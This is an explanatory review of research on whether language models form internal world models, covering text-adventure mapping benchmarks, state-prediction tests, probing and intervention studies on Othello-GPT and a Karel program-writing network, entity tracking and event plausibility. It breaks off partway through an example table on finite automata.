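A text adventure is a computer game in which the player types commands such as "north" or "open mailbox" and the program replies with a description. Researchers give a language model a play log, the record of commands and replies from one session, and ask how the places in it connect. Each reply describes only the room the player has just reached, so the model has to put the map together from separate moves. In most tests with altered programming languages, by contrast, the prompt stated the new rule the model had to follow.

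### A map of six rooms

Here is an invented log with seven moves.

| Move | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Gatehouse. Exits lead north and east. |
| 1 | north | Courtyard. Exits lead east and south. |
| 2 | east | Scullery. A door leads west, and a chute drops through the floor. |
| 3 | down | You slide down the chute, which is too steep to climb. Cistern. Tunnels lead west and south. |
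| 4 | west | The tunnel curves to the north. Fern Cave. The only exit leads south. |
| 5 | south | Cistern. Tunnels lead west and south. |
| 6 | south | Boathouse. Exits lead north and west. |
| 7 | west | Gatehouse. Exits lead north and east. |

Drawing the map requires recognizing that the player visits the Cistern twice and ends up back at the Gatehouse. The seven moves then give seven connections. Each of the four unused exits points back the way the player came, so it probably leads to the previous room.

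| Room | Exits used in the log | Exits inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gatehouse | north to Courtyard | east to Boathouse |
| Courtyard | east to Scullery | south to Gatehouse |
| Scullery | down to Cistern | west to Courtyard |
| Cistern | west to Fern Cave, south to Boathouse | |
| Fern Cave | south to Cistern | |
| Boathouse | west to Gatehouse | north to Cistern |

Moving in the opposite direction does not always take the player back. The player cannot climb the chute, and because the tunnel curves, the player goes west to enter Fern Cave but south to leave it.

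Suppose someone asks for a route from Fern Cave to the Scullery. The player got from the Scullery to Fern Cave by going down and then west. Reversing those moves gives "east, up", but neither move is possible. On the map, the route is south, south, west, north, east. It joins the last three moves in the log to the first two, and the player never walked it.

A model can answer some other questions by copying from the log. For example, move 4 shows where west leads from the Cistern. For a route from the Courtyard to the Boathouse, a model could copy moves 2 to 6, which work but include an unnecessary trip to Fern Cave. The map has a shorter route, south and then east, that uses only exits the player never took. If a test accepts any working route, a model can therefore pass it by copying.

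### First tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck and his colleagues invented a house and had GPT-4 explore it through text, then describe and draw what it had found. GPT-4 didn't visit the whole house, but it got the part it had visited right. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would succeed or how it would handle a stranger layout.

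Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, ran a scored test of ChatGPT using Zork I, a game about searching an underground empire for treasure. They gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough, one at a time, and told it to remember where the places were relative to each other. Then they asked where certain moves would lead and how to get from one place to another. Some questions used moves from the log, and others reversed them.

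| Question | Moves in the log | Reversed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where does one move lead? | 75.0% | 29.1% |
| Where do two moves lead? | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Which move leads to a neighbouring place? | 65.6% | 45.0% |
| Which two moves lead to a place further away? | 38.7% | 3.8% |

ChatGPT did much worse with reversed moves, and Tsai and colleagues conclude that it had memorized parts of the log without learning a world model. The scores for two moves support this more strongly for routes than for destinations. If ChatGPT had handled each move independently, its accuracy for two moves would be the square of its accuracy for one. For destinations, that gives 56% for moves in the log and 8% for reversed moves, close to the actual scores. For routes through reversed moves, it gives 20%, but ChatGPT scored only 3.8%. To find such a route, it had to choose an intermediate room that the question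 did not mention.

Some of the failures may have occurred because early moves had dropped out of the text ChatGPT could still process. It wrote a reply after every step, which made the conversation much longer than the log.

### Finding a destination and finding a route

*MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger test by several of the same researchers, contains 21,046 questions about destinations and 14,698 about routes, based on walkthroughs of 53 games. A question counts as easy if every move on the path was in the part of the log that the model received, and hard if at least one was missing. Most of the missing moves were reversals. The researchers tried these reversals in the games and discarded any that failed. Like the chute, some moves in Zork I are one-way. For example, a player who prays at the Altar ends up in the Forest and can't pray to get back.

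Because of this check, assuming that every passage runs both ways will never cause a model to get a destination question wrong. A route question can expose the assumption, but only if the obvious way back is blocked and the player must take another route.

For destinations, a model could get partial credit. Its score for each answer was

c = 1 − d/ℓ,

where d is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn the answer into the right name and ℓ is the length of the longer name. A model that answers "Gallery" when the player is in the Cellar scores 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43, for being in the wrong room. *MANGO* also reports a stricter score, which counts an answer only if every step the model wrote on the way was right. The table gives both scores for questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered.

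| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, strict | GPT-4, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, easy | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Destination, hard | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Route, easy | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Route, hard | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 seems better at finding destinations than at finding routes, but on hard questions its strict scores are higher for routes. One reason may be that the path in a destination question is fixed and can be long and winding, while in a route question the model can choose a short one.

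GPT-3.5 found almost no routes that included moves missing from the log, as one would expect of a system that copies. GPT-4 found nearly half of them, and its score was only 0.10 lower than for easy routes, which copying from the log can't explain. But people answered a random sample of the questions perfectly, while GPT-4 sometimes invented rooms or connections. It also did worse on larger maps, on longer paths and in games where rooms had similar names. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 used a general method but carried it out unreliably.

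### Logs rewritten as fiction

A map question is harder if the text doesn't separate the moves. Tikhonov (2024), in *PLUGH*, turned parts of play logs from 48 games into 125 short pieces of fiction and asked models to list the locations and which ones connect. The average map had between eight and nine locations. The score was

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the model's map that is correct and R is the share of the true map that the model found. With three worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored 78.8% and GPT-4o 72.0%.

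Some of the mistakes had little to do with spatial reasoning. Models included places that a character had only seen in the distance, and smaller models sometimes treated containers and other objects as locations. People could disagree about whether a closet inside a room is a separate location. Without worked examples, GPT-4o found 75.2% of the true map, but only 62.5% of what it wrote was correct.

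Other tasks asked for the character's path, forwards or backwards, as a list of places. The score was how much of the list needed correcting, so lower was better. With three examples, GPT-4o scored 9.3% forwards and 12.4% backwards, while GPT-3.5 scored 28.2% and 59.5%. GPT-3.5 evidently had trouble with reversal itself, since both lists contain the same places.

Tikhonov asked for maps without directions, so the test can't show whether a model distinguishes one-way passages from two-way ones. On such a map of the six rooms, a line joins the Cistern to the Scullery. A model could get full marks for drawing that line even if it would wrongly route the player up the one-way chute between the two rooms.

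### Predicting how a game changes

A world model has to include how things change, which a map of fixed rooms leaves out. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on this with 31 small games about science and everyday tasks. GPT-4 received a complete description of the current state, the player's action and, in most tests, the rules of the game, and had to write out the next state. Because GPT-4 didn't have to remember or discover the current state, the test separates prediction from memory and exploration.

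When something should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It was right up to 77.1% of the time about the direct effects of an action, and up to 49.7% of the time about changes that followed without further action. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, for example, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup then fills with water. Many errors involved temperatures and other properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. At 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake would be less than 1%.

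Four of the researchers did the task themselves and averaged 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored 49%. But they took the sample from the five games in which GPT-4 did worst at predicting direct effects, so the comparison exaggerates the usual gap.

These results show that GPT-4 could not reliably apply the rules of even a small world. But it predicted most direct effects correctly, so it may still have had some grasp of the rules.

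### Why models fail when they play

Newer tests mostly have models play the games instead of reading someone else's log. Low scores are weak evidence of poor mapping, because a model can have a perfect map of the rooms it has visited and still get stuck on a puzzle, forget an earlier discovery or never explore beyond the first few rooms.

An experiment in *MANGO* tested how much map information helps models choose actions. The researchers picked 284 points in the games where the best action was to move somewhere, and asked models for the next action. GPT-4 chose correctly 149 times from the log alone and 205 times when the prompt also listed the nearby locations. So missing map knowledge explains some of its failures, but it still chose wrongly in 79 cases when given the nearby locations.

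*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 games from Infocom, the publisher of Zork I, for up to 500 steps each. The models had no outside tools, but their prompts contained the full session history. Adding the official hint booklets to the prompt raised GPT-5's average progress through the games' main checkpoints from 37.8% to 70.0%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 33.9% to 68.0%. Since the hints helped so much, puzzles probably held the models back more than getting lost did.

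One failure does look like a mapping problem. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse their moves. Phan and colleagues see this as a fundamental difficulty in building and using a mental map. But the models may also have forgotten their moves, since the history could run to more than 100,000 tokens and they misremembered things that required no map. In *Zork I*, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room.

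Questions that test only memory would help separate the two explanations. *EMemBench* (2026) has templates for such questions about text games, including what the player did at a given step and where they were beforehand. If a model can list its moves up the cliff but can't reverse them, it has a mapping problem. If it can't list them, its failure on the cliff doesn't show whether it also has a mapping problem.

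Models released a few months later still played Zork I badly. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, among others. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only about 75 of 350 points, and instructions based on the game's manual did not help. ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. It needed no map to know that the mailbox was empty, so this was a failure to use the record of the session.

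Gerrits also criticizes how Claude tried to map a maze of "twisty little passages, all alike". Claude planned to drop objects to mark its path, which Gerrits considers redundant because Claude could retrace its steps from the chat history. But when all the rooms look the same, a dropped object shows when the player has returned to a room, which a list of moves can't do. Claude's method was sound, although in one game it made the mistake of dropping the lantern, which it later needed in a dark area.

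*zork-bench* (Aiken, 2026) compared models playing Zork with no map, with a tool for drawing their own map, and with a complete map from the start. When they drew their own maps, the models discovered new rooms at similar rates. With the complete map, their results varied widely, perhaps because it added so much text to the prompt. Most models found fewer than half the rooms in 500 turns. Mapping was probably not the main obstacle, because if it had been, a complete map should have helped all of the models.

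Aiken also had people who were new to Zork play for an hour. They got about as far as the models, except for Claude Sonnet, which did better than they did. The game is hard, and human beginners also wander around without finding much treasure, so a low score isn't a sign that a model is failing in a way people don't.

### Familiar games and new ones

Fans have published maps and walkthroughs of Zork for decades, so a model could answer questions about a log from memorized text about the game. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Zork, it correctly said that the player collects treasures and solves puzzles, but wrongly said that the final aim was to defeat an evil wizard. Its walkthrough was partly invented and put a lantern in the mailbox. GPT-4 may have memorized more, and recall could account for some of its success on the hard routes in *MANGO*. Rewriting the logs as fiction only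 partly guards against recall, because Tikhonov kept the location names. One of the maps includes "Y2" and "Plover Room", which fans of *Colossal Cave Adventure* would recognize.

Contamination usually raises scores, so it can't explain why models play Zork badly, but it makes their successes harder to interpret. Aiken gives the example of a model that enters the Loud Room and immediately types "echo", which solves the puzzle there. A player who had to work out the answer would be unlikely to type it straight away.

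To control for this, Aiken built a way to change the facts of the game, so that a jewelled egg in a tree can become a pot of gold under a mushroom, for example. Aiken had not yet reported results from the altered version when introducing the test in April 2026. For mapping, changing the layout would be more informative, and would be comparable to the ThonPy test for Python. If a log showed that a familiar door in Zork now led somewhere else, a model relying on memory would still give directions based on the old layout.

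A newly written game avoids the problem more completely. One designer built a ten-room dungeon in which the player has to find three keys. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, from June 2026, reports that models were still bad at it. In a later post on the LessWrong forum, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the designer describes the first complete solution.

Solving the central puzzle requires tracking a map that changes. A crank in one room rotates another room two rooms away, which opens and closes passages. Earlier models often placed the rooms correctly but treated two openings as aligned only if they faced the same way. In fact, a passage from the entrance hall north into the rotating room needs an opening on the hall's north side and another on the rotating room's south side.

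Claude Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, then that it opened a lock. It went to check each guess and found both wrong. On the way back, it noticed that a passage to the north had opened, and it then correctly recorded what the crank did. It finished the game in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect player. The designer had described the puzzle online in April, but Claude's wrong guesses suggest that it was not recalling a solution.

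This is good evidence that a current model can work out an unfamiliar layout that changes as it plays. But it is a single successful run, and the software around the model helped by giving Claude a tool for drawing maps, making it state and test hypotheses, and keeping a diagram of causes and effects. The designer had adjusted this software the night before. Nobody can tell from one run how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the software.

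### A map in the network or on the page

A model can give a correct route without having a map inside it. Ding and colleagues asked models to write down every room on the way, which lets a model use the page as its memory. It could find the route from Fern Cave to the Scullery like this:

1. It writes "Fern Cave" and looks for a move in the log that starts there. South leads to the Cistern.
2. It writes "Cistern" and does the same. West leads back to Fern Cave, so it ignores that move. South leads to the Boathouse.
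3. It continues through the Gatehouse and the Courtyard until it reaches the Scullery.
4. It reads off the moves it has written down: south, south, west, north, east.

At each step, the network only has to find the right line in the log and copy the name of the next room, so it never has to represent all six rooms together. An induction head, the mechanism for completing repeated sequences, finds and copies text in a similar way with names such as "Michael Jordan".

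Even so, the procedure works for any map, so a model that uses it has learned an abstraction. It may still lack a world model inside the network, just as a person who draws a good map on paper while playing a text adventure may not be able to find their way without it.

Models can also lack the skill of writing out a map. *MANGO* tested whether GPT-3.5 could turn logs from six of the games into lists of connections. When the model received a few examples and handled one move at a time, it got 70.5% of the connections right. When it had to convert the whole log at once, it got 6.3%, because one mistake made everything after it wrong. Neither success nor failure at writing out a map therefore shows whether the network has an internal one.

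Making the model answer immediately would prevent it from working out the route in writing. But the network could still look up one move after another in successive layers, so a correct answer would not prove that it had a map. It could also give good directions with an inaccurate map, as researchers found with a network trained on taxi rides in Manhattan.

The kind of solution a network learns can depend on its training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 to move around grids. The version that learned to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of the grid, while versions that learned to produce efficient routes to a goal relied on the directions in their input throughout the network. The researchers could tell these two methods of navigation apart only by analysing the networks' internal workings.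 Others have similarly probed language models reading stories from TextWorld, a program that generates simple text adventures.

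## Looking for world models inside the network

A model can navigate a text adventure by writing out each step, even if the network contains no internal map. Researchers use probes and interventions to look for one.

### How a probe works

Suppose a network reads lists of moves in a board game, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents the state of one square, which can be empty, black or white. The researcher runs the network on thousands of games. After each move, the researcher records the activations, a list of numbers x, together with the true state of the square. A linear probe turns x into a probability for each state:

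p(x) = softmax(Wx).

W is a table with one row of weights for each state. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives each state a score. The softmax function then turns the three scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)).

Training the probe adjusts W to give the true state a higher probability and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new games. A nonlinear probe has at least one extra layer, so it can compute things that a weighted sum cannot.

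High accuracy alone proves little, because the probe may be working out the board itself. The moves determine the board, so even if the activations contain only a record of the moves, a powerful probe could learn the rules of the game from its training examples and reconstruct the board. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, the computer scientist Charles Jin compares a probe to a forensic analyst who searches a pile of data for a robot's movements. The pile might contain only the robot's instructions, which the analyst has found a clever way to follow.

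One control is to probe an untrained network, which has the same design but random parameters. Its activations still carry some information about the input, so a probe can do better than chance. Only the improvement in probe accuracy from training the network can count as evidence that the network learned something.

Another is a control task. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a version that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes that identify parts of speech. It assigns each word a random part of speech and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned random labels, so if the second probe does well, the probe must have memorized them.

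Even a probe that passes both controls may have found information that the network never uses. To test this, researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the network's next move fits that board.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not what colour it is now.

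In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The input represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which start with discs on them. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that, for example, C4 is next to C5.

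On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That version's error rate on games outside its training data was 0.02%. Different games can lead to the same board, so some of the boards may have come up in training, but the network never received a board in any form.

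They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so it was not simply computing the board from the record of the moves that any network would contain. But training might have made that record easier to use without producing a representation of the board, so Li and colleagues also tried interventions.

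To see what such a change should do, imagine a row with a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, Black would have nothing to trap in that row, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another direction.

Li and colleagues left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square switched to the other colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise pick up traces of the original board. They then used the altered board to count the moves that the network wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

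They also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have reached these boards, so the network could not have found its moves by recalling a game that did. This is strong evidence that the network used the represented board to choose moves. The result doesn't show that a single general rule connects the board to the moves, and later researchers found that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules.

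### Squares coded as "mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed to find the board, so the nonlinear probe that succeeded may have been computing much of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for the linear probes' failure. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

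To see why this defeats a linear probe, let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = s × t.

No weighted sum of s and t equals their product in all four cases. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour from them, even if the activations represent both perfectly. A probe that could tell which squares had discs but had to guess their colours would get half of the 47% wrong, or about 24% of all squares. The linear probes of Li and colleagues had done only slightly better.

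Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes trained on black and white reached 75.0%, and always choosing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game would give 61.8%. The network had already computed which discs had been flipped, so the earlier nonlinear probe only had to combine ownership with whose turn it was.

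"Mine" and "yours" are also convenient categories for this task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. With black and white, a network would need either two versions of the rule or an extra step.

The simpler representation allowed a simpler intervention. To change a disc from the opponent's to the player's, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer:

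x′ = x + αv,

where v is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" and α sets the strength of the change. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per board, about as low as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", and errors then fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The internal board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes found the legal moves before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the board representation changed the network's moves in the endgame, with an average of only 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspected the network had more than one way to find a legal move.

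### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard looked for a similar representation in a network that writes programs. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

Each training text described five grids before a program ran and the same five grids afterwards, followed by the program. The training set contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. The 350-million-parameter network learned to predict the text one token at a time. After training, it received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. It succeeded 92.4% of the time.

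The training texts never showed what happened in the middle of a program. Suppose the robot starts facing east and the program is "move, turn left, move". After the first command, the robot is one square east of its start. After the second, it is in the same place but facing north. The text gives only the grids before the first command and after the last. Jin and Rinard tested whether probes could recover the robot's intermediate states from the network's activations as it wrote each command. Each state included the robot's position relative to its start, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

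The network's programs changed in three stages:

1. For the first half of training, they were repetitive, and only about 10% were correct. At one point, the network answered every problem with nine commands to pick up a marker.
2. In the next quarter, they became much more varied and looked more like the programs in the training data, but accuracy rose only to 25%.
3. In the last quarter, their variety stayed about the same while accuracy rose above 90%.

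The probes did worst in the second stage and improved steadily in the third, as the network wrote more correct programs. At the end, the linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy, and the most powerful nonlinear probe reached 82.3%.

These figures don't show whether the network or the probe learned what the commands do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands after training the network. They kept the network's programs and activations, recalculated the robot's path under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that path from the activations. If the activations contained only a record of the commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the original ones.

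| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Nonlinear, with an extra layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represented the original ones. But the last column may exaggerate the effect. In the original language, the two marker commands don't move or turn the robot, so a probe working from a record of the commands could ignore them. With all five meanings changed, every command moves or turns the robot, so the probe would have more to compute.

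Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the drop is then only 1.7 to 5.9 points. That may understate what the network represented, because the new path is a mirror image of the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe could find the original path in the activations and reflect it. The control therefore supports the conclusion, but it doesn't measure how much of the 82.3% came from the network.

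The evidence that the network represented future steps is weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but assuming that the state would not change gave 75.6%. For one command ahead, this assumption was more accurate than the probe.

Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to see whether the programs changed. Rinard told MIT News that their results are consistent with the network using its internal model to solve the problems, but that the experiments were not designed to test this. Othello-GPT provides better evidence on this question. The Karel network's success also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about learning from code alone, because the network received inputs paired with outputs as well as code, and Bender and Koller withheld such pairs in their Java example.

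### What toy networks can show

Like the networks that learned modular addition, Othello-GPT and the Karel network each had a single narrow task and plenty of examples. A chatbot's training data contain far fewer examples of most situations, and its parameters also have to handle recipes, contracts and many other kinds of text. It might rely on rough associations where a specialized network would learn to track the board.

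This is a good reason not to generalize from these networks to ChatGPT. But they do show that learning to predict the next token can produce a representation of something the text never describes.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models learned similar features of it, so the result does not depend on the network that Li and colleagues used. But these models were trained on Othello games, and the harder question is whether models form such representations from ordinary text.

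### Beakers and treasure chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) examined BART and T5, two language models already trained on web pages and other ordinary text. They trained the models further on either Alchemy or TextWorld texts. Alchemy texts describe the coloured liquids in a row of beakers, then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld texts are play logs from simple text adventures.

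In both, the situation changes in ways that the text does not state. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty. The probe received the model's activations for the relevant words and a statement such as "the chest is empty", and classified the statement as true, false or unknown. "Unknown" was a possible answer because the player might not have looked inside the chest yet.

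The table shows how often the probe got every statement about an object right, and how often it got every statement about the whole situation right. The baseline assumes that nothing has changed since the start of the text.

| | BART | T5 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, each object | 95.2% | 96.9% | 74.1% |
| TextWorld, whole situation | 48.7% | 53.8% | 9.7% |
| Alchemy, each object | 75.0% | 75.5% | 62.7% |
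| Alchemy, whole situation | 7.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

The scores for single objects are inflated because most objects in a short text don't change. Kim and Schuster argued in 2023 that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases. The scores for whole situations are harder to inflate this way, since one missed change makes the answer wrong. By that measure, the models represented TextWorld fairly well and Alchemy poorly.

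Most of this ability came from ordinary text. Models trained only on TextWorld logs got at most 14.4% of whole situations right. With ordinary text and no TextWorld training, BART scored 23.2% and T5 scored 38.9%. This partly answers the objection about toy networks, since training on ordinary text had given these models something that helped them keep track of chests and keys. Li, Nye and Andreas also report that editing the representations changed the models' text in predictable ways.

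BART and T5 are old and small by current standards. A newer study, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), looked for a similar ability in a wider range of models, but it tested their outputs instead of their activations. It used short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The hardest stories had four objects in four places.

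Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation in which the character picks up the object from the right place than to one in which the place is wrong. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Guessing would give 50%. People who chose between two answers averaged 79.3%, a level that Pythia reached with 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect even on the hardest stories.

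People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so they might have done better with more time. Drożdż and Heilbron set these limits to measure how people follow a story as they read rather than how well they can solve it as a puzzle.

To check whether the models relied on which objects usually go in which places, researchers replaced the objects with made-up words such as "gallel", or with unlikely things such as a volcano or silence. Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, so the models did not need to have read about an object in a given place to track it there.

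But they may not have needed a picture of the room either. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron publish, a simple rule gives the answer: take the object's destination from the last sentence that says it moved. This rule also works for objects with made-up names. It would not show that the chest is empty once the key has gone, because no sentence says so.

### Possible and impossible events

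A world model should also represent what can happen. This is difficult to learn from text because text describes dragons and miracles as well as ordinary events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides events into four categories. Cooling a drink with ice is probable, cooling it with snow is improbable, and cooling it with fire is impossible. Cooling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

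One simple test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found that these probabilities distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. But *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues) showed that they can be badly misleading. Under some conditions, models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did worse than chance. They assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than to an event that was merely unusual, presumably because brakes and cars often appear together in text.

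Lepori and colleagues looked at the activations instead. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category and recorded the activations at the final full stop. If rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two sentences in pair i, the average difference over n pairs is

v = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻).

For a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's activations with v. The sentence with the higher result should belong to the first category. Apart from choosing a layer, the method only takes an average, so it has little capacity to solve the problem on its own.

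They built the directions from sentences about physical impossibilities and nonsense, chosen so that all four categories should be about equally common in text. They then tested the directions on other kinds of sentences. Some described biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with wings. Others came in pairs that used the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and the laptop buying the teacher.

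In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. They were right about 85% of the time on the hardest one, between improbable and impossible events, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). Results were mixed for smaller models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

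The directions also reflected human uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared this with predictions from sentence probability. These are the results for Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for..." | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
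|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These percentages come from a small statistical model that Lepori and colleagues fitted to people's answers about other events, not from Gemma 2 itself. But the statistical model could distinguish five days from five years only because Gemma's activations differed between the two.

Lepori and colleagues also tried interventions, which they describe as preliminary. Gemma 2 normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When they added the direction for impossible events, the completions included "new song" and "video game". But some edited outputs were fragments, and Llama 3.2 still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat after an edit that should have produced nonsense. The edits also made the text less probable on average,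 as expected, but damage to the activations could have the same effect.

Brown's announcement presents the study as evidence that the models have a basic understanding of the real world. The results show that the models separate possible from impossible events better than their output probabilities suggest, but not that they represent why fire cannot cool a drink. Lepori and colleagues propose testing for such knowledge with sentences that break particular physical laws.

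### Whether the text already contains the map

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, makes a similar claim about where places are and when things happened. One objection is that the statistics of text may already contain a map of places. A town's name often appears with the names of its neighbours, its region and its roads, so a program that only counted which names occur together could probably place many towns roughly correctly. A probe might therefore find a map in a network that had learned little more than those counts.

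The objection can also apply to events. Kauf et al. (2023) found that important parts of event knowledge in language models emerge from patterns in how people use words. The models were worse at separating likely from unlikely events than at separating possible from impossible ones.

A network that learned its map from text still has a map. People also learn where distant cities are by reading, and a map is no less accurate because someone could have drawn it from word counts. The source matters more when we ask whether a network has learned a rule, because counting words may be enough to place familiar towns but not to work out a new situation.

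On that question, the objection is weaker against Othello-GPT. Although the moves determine the board, so that in a sense the board was always in the text, the network still had to work out the effects of later moves, many of them on other squares, to find the colour of a disc. It did this in games that were not in its training data. A stored map of real towns would not show that a network could work out how the Gatehouse, the Cistern and the one-way chute connect in a play log it had not been trained on.

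## Whether the internal world models are coherent and used

A network could do well on both probe and intervention tests and still have a map whose parts contradict each other, or one that it uses for only one task. Researchers have looked for both problems in small networks trained on taxi routes, orbits and board games. In 2026, they looked for the second in language models that had to learn a layout from the prompt.

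### Two tests of a world model

A common check for a world model is whether the network's next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a network with no world model can pass this check. In their example, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns with 1,000 spaces each, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A network that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

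Their own tests treat the world as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads. According to a classic theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

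Suppose a travel pass is good for two rides, and each day its holder either rides or waits. Waiting is always legal, but riding is legal only while the pass has a ride left. The automaton has three states: two rides left, one ride left and none.

| History | Rides left | Is "ride" legal next? | Is "ride, ride" legal next? |
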